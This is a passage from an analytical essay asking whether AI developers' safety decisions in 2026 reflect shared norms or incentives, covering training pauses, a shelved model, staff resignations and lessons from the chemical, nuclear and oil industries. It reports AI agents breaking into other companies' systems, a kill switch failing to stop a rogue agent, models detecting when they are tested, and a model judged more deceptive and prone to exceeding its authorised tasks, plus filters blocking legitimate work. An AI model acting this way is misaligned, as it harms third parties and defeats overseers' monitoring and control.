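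The strictest form of the restriction lasted about two months. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but passes risky requests to a weaker one. A company manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and that the filter would also catch some legitimate scientific and security work (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The founder of a company that routes users' requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Around the start of September, Anthropic changed its safeguards to address the complaint.

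The safeguards therefore had a commercial cost, and Anthropic relaxed them after about three months. It had said in June that it would improve them over time, and a more accurate filter can block less legitimate work without letting more dangerous work through. The company may have been responding to lost customers, better technology or both.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also mentions a less generous explanation for the original restriction. Some observers saw it as a way to persuade the market that Anthropic had the most powerful technology. The article itself considers it reasonable to have separate restricted and public versions while security teams prepare. The US government then ordered restrictions on Fable within days of its release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. So officials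 also took the danger seriously, and a company that expected them to intervene had a reason to be careful first.

### The pauses after the summer's break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It describes reviewing each research workload to decide whether it could safely resume, and isolating software written by its models more strictly. As of eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI had not said when its largest training run of this kind would restart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

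These pauses interrupted the companies' most valuable work, but they came after the harm and under heavy pressure. A company whose software breaks into another company's computers may face lawsuits, and both developers were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. According to TechSpot, OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had also signed a letter in favour of pacing development.

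The break-ins also gave the companies new information. A leader who had thought such an event unlikely would now consider it much more likely, and might pause even without a threat from a senator. Because the new evidence and the new pressure arrived together, their timing does not distinguish the effects of beliefs from those of incentives.

How the companies disclosed their incidents may be more informative. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. Hugging Face detected an intrusion before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Nine days after that announcement, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

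Anthropic's search is consistent with a developer wanting to admit and fix its failures, while Google's disclosure looks more like a response to exposure. But Anthropic searched after others had started looking for such incidents, and California law already required developers to report critical ones quickly. The search would have been stronger evidence of that motive if Anthropic had done it before OpenAI's announcement.

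### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a new flagship.

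This is probably the clearest case of a leading developer holding back a finished product because of its own tests. OpenAI had already paid to build the model, and it knew more about the test results than anyone outside the company. It could have released the model with a reassuring safety report, as critics say it did with GPT-5.3-Codex seven months earlier.

Still, a deceptive model that exceeds its permissions is a bad product. A business that lets the model work on its network could lose data, and would blame OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, a second one would have damaged the company more than the first. A company that cared only about profit would also have waited if it expected a faulty launch to cost more than a month's delay.

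OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. These requirements are more informative than a single delay, because the company has to apply them to models whose results it doesn't yet know. But they are new, and have operated only while politicians, customers and journalists were watching closely. If OpenAI still holds back models after that attention fades, incentives will explain less of its conduct.

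### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November. The company wanted the extra six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had not discovered a new danger. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

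Amodei called the delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. The financial cost is less clear. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise gives no sign that investors objected to the delay, but it doesn't show that they liked it either, because one day's price also reflects other news.

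Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why caution can benefit a company. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Other companies then become much more interested in that practice, he says, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. He calls these "market-like forces". So the head of the company that started the race to the top expects it to influence rivals largely through incentives, whether or not they come to care about safety. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, a claim outsiders cannot easily check.

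The delay seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier statements about stopping alone. In June 2026 it offered to slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Rambler's Russian-language *Anthropic призвала сделать паузу в разработке нейросетей и ИИ-моделей* reports that Anthropic added that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing except to change which developer leads. Five months later Anthropic slowed down without waiting for such an agreement.

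The two positions are compatible if Anthropic can delay briefly without losing its place. Its rivals had also become more cautious. OpenAI had paused training in the summer, and in September it shelved a model and said it would promote international standards for when development should slow or stop. When rivals slow down, a company that delays loses fewer customers and is less likely to leave a careless company in front. That would make waiting easier both for a developer that seeks profit and for one that wants a safe outcome.

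These events also show that a company can pause without having promised to. Anthropic interrupted or delayed its training twice in the year it dropped its pause commitment, and a policy requirement does not appear to have been the reason either time. Steven Adler, quoted by Nolan, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify. A rival deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on a pause that depends on how Anthropic's leaders see the situation at the time.

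### Who objects when a company breaks its word?

The reaction to a breach can show that a norm exists, even when the breach suggests that the norm is weak. Anthropic published a long justification for version 3.0, and newspapers reported a broken pledge. If nobody had expected the company to keep its promise, version 3.0 would have been a routine change to a company document.

The objections continued for months. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cited the decision to drop the unilateral pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl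 and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

It is less certain which norm the signatories were defending. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and presumably do not think Anthropic ought to pause. But anyone can object to a company that warns of a danger while creating it, or that makes a promise and withdraws it. The statement is therefore good evidence of a norm against hypocrisy, and somewhat weaker evidence of a norm that developers should stop when they cannot manage the risks.

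The best-known objections to the breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI came from researchers, journalists and campaigners. Rival developers, who would have to enforce a norm among themselves, said much less. They may have wanted the same freedom to break commitments, or feared questions about their own frameworks. For now, outside observers seem to expect developers to keep their safety promises more strongly than the developers themselves do.

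Critics also focus most on the companies that promise the most. Mistral AI had not published its promised framework by late 2025, but this seems to have attracted far less criticism than Anthropic's openly explained retreat. Such criticism gives companies a reason to keep ambitious promises they have already made, but it also gives others a reason not to make any.

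## What do staff and leaders do when following the norm costs them personally?

Rival developers said little when one of them broke or rewrote a safety promise in 2026, but many of their employees spoke publicly about the danger, and some resigned. An individual's choice, such as resigning, is easier to interpret than a company's. A company's decision to delay a model combines the motives of researchers, lawyers, managers and investors. When someone resigns, outsiders can often estimate what the person gave up, and can compare their stated reasons with what they said earlier and did next.

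Suppose an employee will receive $2 million in shares if she stays two more months, but she leaves today. Leaving now instead of in two months must have been worth at least $2 million to her. We can infer from this how much she wanted to leave, but not why. She may have come to think a catastrophe is more likely, or she may have decided that she does not want to take part in risking one. If she is already rich, giving up the shares is also weaker evidence of how much she wanted to leave.

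Even if every researcher at a developer follows the safety norm for its own sake, the company may not. Researchers control how carefully they do their own work, but leaders decide when to train and launch models, and leaders need investors. The staff's views become an interest of the company only if staff can block decisions, persuade the leaders or replace them. Otherwise, leaders consider those views only because unhappy researchers may quit.

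### A letter that cost little to sign

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and more people signed over the following weeks.

The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development across the industry, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

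Signing was fairly safe at the companies where most of the signatories work. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety. A signatory could still lose standing among peers, and one OpenAI employee expected objections from followers who want AI to advance faster. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Signing at a company that had not endorsed the letter would have been riskier and therefore better evidence of conviction.

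The letter's ambiguous wording also made it easy to sign, since someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both want the government to prepare. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was wise because it attracted more people. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research organisation that has long warned about advanced AI, thinks it plays down the danger. The letter is good evidence that many employees want a slowdown to be possible, but much weaker evidence that they would accept one that reduced the value of their shares.

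Most of the reasons signatories gave are beliefs about risks and rivals. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no developer is willing to stop alone, so they have to coordinate. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, came closer to describing a change in what he wants. He used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wishes they were harder, even though his company depends on them. He may have wanted AI to turn out well all along and concluded only recently that faster progress makes this less likely. In that case, his derived interest would have changed but not his fundamental one.

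Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the number of signatories on the first evening with the number of employees that LinkedIn listed for each company:

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatories | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |

These shares do not measure how many employees are worried. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and many others may not have heard of the letter in time. But the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is large enough to need an explanation. Anthropic may attract people who already care about safety, or working there may make them care. Signing may also be easier when the chief executive has signed.

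Surveys could in principle measure these views better, but most of their questions are about beliefs. AI Impacts, a research group, polled machine learning researchers in 2022. The typical respondent saw a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10 percent chance when the question was about humans losing control of AI. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the answers seem to depend heavily on the wording. They also predate the safety norms of 2023 and do not show what a researcher would give up to lower the risk.

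### Leaving before the shares arrive

Jacob Coxon gave up considerably more than a signatory did. In September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he announced that he was leaving the industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six to keep any of his shares. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised, so his criticism could have cost him money there too.

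He could have waited two months, collected the shares and then resigned, so money was not all he wanted. Perhaps he did not want to take part for another two months, which would be a preference about his own conduct. Or perhaps he wanted people to believe his warning, in which case he may have cared mainly about the outcome. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, and a critic who has just given up his shares is more convincing than one who has cashed them in.

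The reasons he gave for leaving are mostly beliefs. He thought that models were becoming harder to monitor and often detected when people were testing them. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so. Nothing in this account suggests that he began to care about human extinction while he worked there. He seems to have lost confidence that any company in the race could handle the danger.

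Two colleagues who shared his fears stayed. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, but he conceded that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

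A high estimate of the risk is therefore not enough to make someone leave. Differences between their jobs may partly explain who left and who stayed. Coxon worked on training new models, while Hubinger and Marks work on making models safe. A person who wanted only to prevent a catastrophe could reasonably give up Coxon's job and keep Hubinger's. So it would be wrong to rank employees' concern for safety by whether they resigned.

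In posts quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalised" what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought neither company was acting responsibly. If he is right, a company can keep racing even when nearly everyone there takes the danger seriously, as the model of several companies competing for AGI also predicts.

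He spent only four months at Anthropic, which weakens his comparison, but a longer stay might have made it harder for him to notice his colleagues' attitude toward rivals. He told Axios that they were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. People who want to push ahead have a reason to believe the worst about their rivals.

### The author of the safety reports

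David Robinson left OpenAI around the beginning of October. The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve major launches. He was probably among the people most involved in writing down the company's safety norms.

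In an essay for The Atlantic, a former OpenAI safety employee criticised the company's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that the time for trial and error is over, which suggests that he once found it acceptable. His beliefs apparently changed as models became more capable, and he concluded that the next error might be too large to fix. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face hack and a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent, so he had recent evidence for this conclusion.

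Robinson's complaint about the company, however, is largely about its identity. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the situation demands a humility that does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. He also thinks Silicon Valley lacks wisdom about what it means to care for people. This is close to what a strong cognitivist would say. OpenAI had a framework, which Robinson had helped write, and people to carry it out, but he thought the company lacked the character to use them well.

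OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, which gives the reply some support. Robinson and the company may disagree more about how much it should know before it starts training than about whether it ever slows down.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. If so, one more careful employee at Anthropic can do little about the main problem. Benton apparently kept the same goal when he left but changed his mind about where to pursue it.

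People who work on safety sometimes resign for reasons other than the safety norm. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week in February 2026, for differing reasons. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, warned that the world was in peril and left to write and study poetry. Simply counting departures would treat his and Benton's as the same kind of evidence.

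### Bengio and the belief he needed

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. His deep learning research helped make today's AI possible, and he addressed the appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety work does not slow the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that a company must win because its rivals or China would be worse, because he thinks nobody is prepared to safely build the AI they are racing to develop.

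His account of his own past is perhaps more useful here than his advice. For years he minimised colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself the risks were remote and others would find solutions in time. When ChatGPT appeared, he saw that AI was much further along than he had assumed and decided to devote himself to reducing the risks. He mentions his children and grandchildren as a reason.

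The simplest interpretation is that he acted differently because he came to think the danger was greater, since he presumably cared about his family before ChatGPT. But he also says that his love of the work had kept his estimate of the danger low. Suppose the evidence supports a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and a researcher who would feel obliged to stop at 2 percent persuades himself that the chance is 1 percent. New evidence that supports 10 percent may raise his estimate only to 1.9 percent, so his behaviour would not visibly change. Later, one more piece of evidence makes the low estimate impossible to defend, and he seems to change overnight.

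An employee with valuable shares could feel the same temptation. If the temptation is common, then what people want affects what they learn, and it is hard to say that a belief came first. But Bengio was describing his motives years later, and people who have changed sides often judge their former reasons harshly.

He was also asking others to give up something he did not have to give up himself. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His call was partly a recruitment appeal, since he told his readers that LawZero and similar groups need people like them, though that does not make him wrong.

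### What leaders risk when they ask for a slower pace

Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Tom's Hardware, and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

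Calling for a law costs a company very little until the law passes. After that, the cost depends on whether everyone has to obey. Suppose a developer's next model would add $8 billion a year to its revenue. A 90-day delay for all developers would postpone about $2 billion of that. If the developer waited alone, it would also lose customers to its rivals, possibly for good.

The companies would not all pay the same price:

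- Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling AI, and both were planning to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. If investors had marked down a $2 trillion company by even 1 percent because they expected slower growth, that would have been $20 billion.
- Google has a large advertising business, so it could probably afford a delay more easily.
- A developer that is behind, whether xAI or another, could use the time to catch up if the wait applied only to the strongest models. If everybody had to wait equally, it would stay behind for longer.

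Nvidia supplies most of the chips for training these models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and said the labs should shut down if experiments have become unsafe. His position suits his company's interests, though some of the people he was criticising also hold positions that suit their own companies.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", the charge that established companies want rules smaller competitors cannot afford. If assessments and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25 percent of it on them, and one with $500 million would spend 10 percent. The rules could burden smaller developers more in this way even if Amodei were sincere.

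The plan only partly fits the charge. The waiting period would be hardest on whichever company had the strongest new model, and Anthropic has often been that company or close to it. A government that could block training could also block Anthropic's. Someone who wanted only to keep competitors out would have little reason to offer either concession. But a profit-seeking company might accept both if it expected them to bind its main rivals too. The plan is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the only aim is to keep competitors out, but it doesn't establish the actual motive.

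So far, leaders have not had to sacrifice much to follow the norm. After Amodei's September proposal, the White House called in the heads of the biggest AI companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the result was a document in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia promised to "self-police". That promise is much closer to what the companies were already doing than to what Amodei had asked for.

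Altman's record shows why spending is better evidence than public statements. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that the team received about 1 or 2 percent, at most a tenth of what was promised. Altman also told the New Yorker that his "vibes" do not match much of traditional AI safety.

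He may nevertheless have changed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the industry might have to pace development. He had known for years that something like this could happen. The break-in may have raised his estimate of the danger, or the estimate may have stayed roughly the same and begun to trouble him more. The formula with p and c treats these as different quantities, but someone who has just been badly frightened may not be able to tell which one changed.

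Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. A leader who believes this does not have to choose between the norm and the next launch, at least until a model like GPT-6.1 Astra fails its tests.

### Did the work change them?

Marks observed that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Working at a developer may teach people to care about safety, but other explanations could produce the same pattern. For example, early recruits to a small company with a safety mission were probably more worried than later hires when they joined. Suppose 70 of a company's first 100 employees worry about catastrophe, as do 160 of the next 400. If the first 100 are now the senior staff and nobody has changed their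 mind, 70 percent of senior staff and 40 percent of junior staff will be worried.

Senior people also know more about unreleased models and alarming test results, so their beliefs may differ from those of junior staff even if they want the same things. They are more likely to own shares outright, so they risk less money by saying what they think.

The 2026 cases mostly fit selection combined with changing beliefs. Coxon and Benton describe what they learned about AI and competition, and neither says they were once indifferent to the danger. Penington's half-wish for slower progress comes closest to a new desire, but a new belief would explain it. Bengio did change his purpose, but ChatGPT prompted the change before developers had agreed on most of their safety norms, so those norms cannot have caused it.

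Working at a developer can also weaken people's commitment to the norm. In an interview with TIME that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues, who had accepted that the race would go on and focused on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of disaster. Some of them may have joined hoping to influence the company's course and then come to want only to make their own work safe. If so, they were also socialised, into the role of a careful employee at a company that races.

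### When the worried people go

Suppose 30 of a developer's 100 researchers would refuse to release an untested model. Ten of them resign in protest, and only two of their ten replacements would refuse, which leaves 22. The company has become less cautious even though nobody in it changed their mind. The effect could be much larger if the ten who resigned included the people who ran the tests.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024, when many researchers working on AGI safety left. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who left, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He was a critic by then and could not speak for everyone who left. Two years later, employees could sign the July letter with the company's endorsement,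 so the departures did not permanently stop staff from voicing concern.

Departures also put pressure on a company from outside. The platform counted more than 115 million views of Coxon's announcement within days, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Benton will be testing companies' systems at METR. People who stay influence leaders mainly by persuading them or withholding approval, while people who leave make carelessness riskier for the company. Following Bengio's call would therefore mean giving up some influence over what companies want to gain more influence over their incentives.

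Whether that is a good trade depends on who remains. Saachi Jain signed the July letter as OpenAI's head of safety, and she was still there in September to explain why GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's standards. Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but found it next to impossible at the company's pace. His successor will probably be someone who read his essay and applied anyway, because the criticism seemed exaggerated or made the job seem more important.

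## What do older industries and arms control show about norms and interests?

AI developers have shared safety norms for only about three years, and most of what they have done in that time has at least two plausible explanations. Other industries have followed similar norms for decades, and researchers have sometimes compared companies that joined a programme with companies that stayed out. The best data of this kind come from the chemical industry.

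### Chemical companies that promised to do better

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to save its own reputation. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association made all its members adopt the Responsible Care programme, which had six codes covering matters such as pollution and emergency planning.

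The programme had some of the same weaknesses as AI safety frameworks. A company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose its own targets. It graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members who ignored the codes, but it expelled none for at least the first decade.

Supporters hoped companies would do more than comply. *Voluntary Codes* describes Responsible Care as "an ethic, an attitude, a method of thinking". King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the program could work without formal penalties. Members might shame the worst polluters, teach each other better methods, or acquire new values that changed their preferences. Any of these should have led members to clean up faster than other companies. But if careless companies joined for the good publicity, members might have cleaned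 up more slowly.

King and Lenox used the emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier for their type of business. They improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

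Over the same period, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report great progress under Responsible Care even though companies outside it were doing at least as well. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 percent reduction in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but that figure alone doesn't show that members improved more than other companies.

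The companies that joined may have been the ones that found it hardest to cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted for this possibility by looking at pressure on a company's other plants. If officials in New Jersey push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, but its plant in Louisiana should not pollute less as a direct result. Even with this correction, they found no reduction at members' plants between 1988 and 2001. In several estimates from an early version of the study, members' plants had 7 to 9 percent more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable plants.

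### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which compared members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates suggest the programme helped.

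An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company that wanted only profit would be glad to learn from others how to prevent explosions, and would have much less reason to reduce its emissions. If members had come to care more about strangers, we would expect both to fall. The results look more like companies sharing knowledge that served interests they already had. (The accident codes may also have been easier to put into practice.)

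If AI developers responded similarly, shared norms would do more to keep their models from damaging customers' systems than from helping someone build a weapon.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how an accident at one chemical company affected other companies' share prices over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. The loss rose to 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the program began.

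Investors now reacted less to accidents at member companies, which benefited members and non-members equally. The programme apparently changed what outsiders believed about the industry without making its members cut their pollution any faster. Investors may have had good reason to change their beliefs, since members probably did have fewer accidents.

### What the auditors checked

King and Lenox suspected that the programme needed informed outsiders who could impose penalties. From 2005, the association required independent auditors to certify its members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found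 no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its pollution, not whether it polluted less. By 2002, government rules also covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so certification had less to add.

An auditor of an AI developer could face the same problem. If the developer's framework commits it only to considering the risks before a launch, the auditor can confirm that it did so and still learn very little about whether the model is safe.

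### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at every plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes INPO's work as a surprising success for self-regulation. The book's title comes from a remark by INPO's founding chairman that each company licensed to run a reactor was a hostage of every other.

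This shared fate does not by itself make a company careful. Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of 26 utilities $1 billion. A utility that neglects maintenance risks $1 billion of its own money and $25 billion of everyone else's. If it cares only about profit, it will ignore the $25 billion. But the other 25 utilities have a strong reason to watch it, and INPO gave them a way to.

The 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects and grades nuclear plants. Every two years, about 20 inspectors, many on loan from other utilities, spend two weeks at each site, and INPO grades the site from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president reads all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the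 spot. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges the best plants less.

Peer pressure did not always work. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy the inspectors, but the plant closed only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered it to. Several executives lost their jobs after INPO condemned their plan for reopening the plant, and other utilities then took INPO more seriously.

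So the utilities had financial reasons to listen to INPO, and they also learned from its inspectors. There is some evidence that INPO changed what people in the industry valued, too. It specifies the responsibilities of each job, which fits the logic of appropriateness, and Rees devotes a chapter to "industrial morality". A former chief nuclear officer compared a top grade to winning an Academy Award. He may have valued the grade for its own sake, but it presumably also helped his career.

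The commission reports that the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. But every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no nonmembers to compare them with, and the regulator was active throughout. Utilities also had good financial reasons to follow INPO's advice, even if they wanted only money. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports INPO's estimate that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

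In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The others had not joined, even though an accident at a start-up could hurt the whole industry, including the start-up's own investors. An adviser to one of the companies said it was too early to commit without knowing how the regulator would oversee small reactors.

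A shared fate therefore does not seem enough to make a company join. The start-ups have not spent decades among INPO's members, and most have no running plant to insure. Some may well join later, and Oklo, one of the nine, hopes to.

The two programmes differ from each other, and from the AI frameworks, in ways that matter for how much AI developers can learn from them:

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | AI safety frameworks |
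|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges compliance | The company | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Mostly the company |
| Who sees the result | The trade association | All the chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator | The public, if the company publishes it |
| What happens to a poor performer | Gentle pressure | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, possible closure | Criticism, and fines under some laws |
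| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by regulation | Very strong |

Competition is the main obstacle to AI developers copying INPO. A utility could lend an engineer to inspect another company's reactor without giving away much of commercial value, but an AI developer that let a rival's engineers examine its unreleased model might lose its lead.

### The same oil companies in two seas

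The commission that praised INPO was investigating the oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. It found that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died, per hour worked, at more than four times the rate of those in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both places.

We would not expect such a large gap if a company valued its workers' safety the same everywhere. The commission blamed differences in culture and regulation. European governments required companies to show they had a complete system for managing safety, while the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, opposed such a requirement for years. The institute also wrote the industry's technical standards, and one industry representative told the commission that the standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator".

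Shell is a partial exception, because it used the European approach on its American rigs although no American law required it to. Shell may have come to value the practice, or it may have found using one system everywhere easier. Still, the overall gap suggests that a company's good conduct under one set of rules is a poor guide to its conduct under another.

### When biologists stopped their experiments

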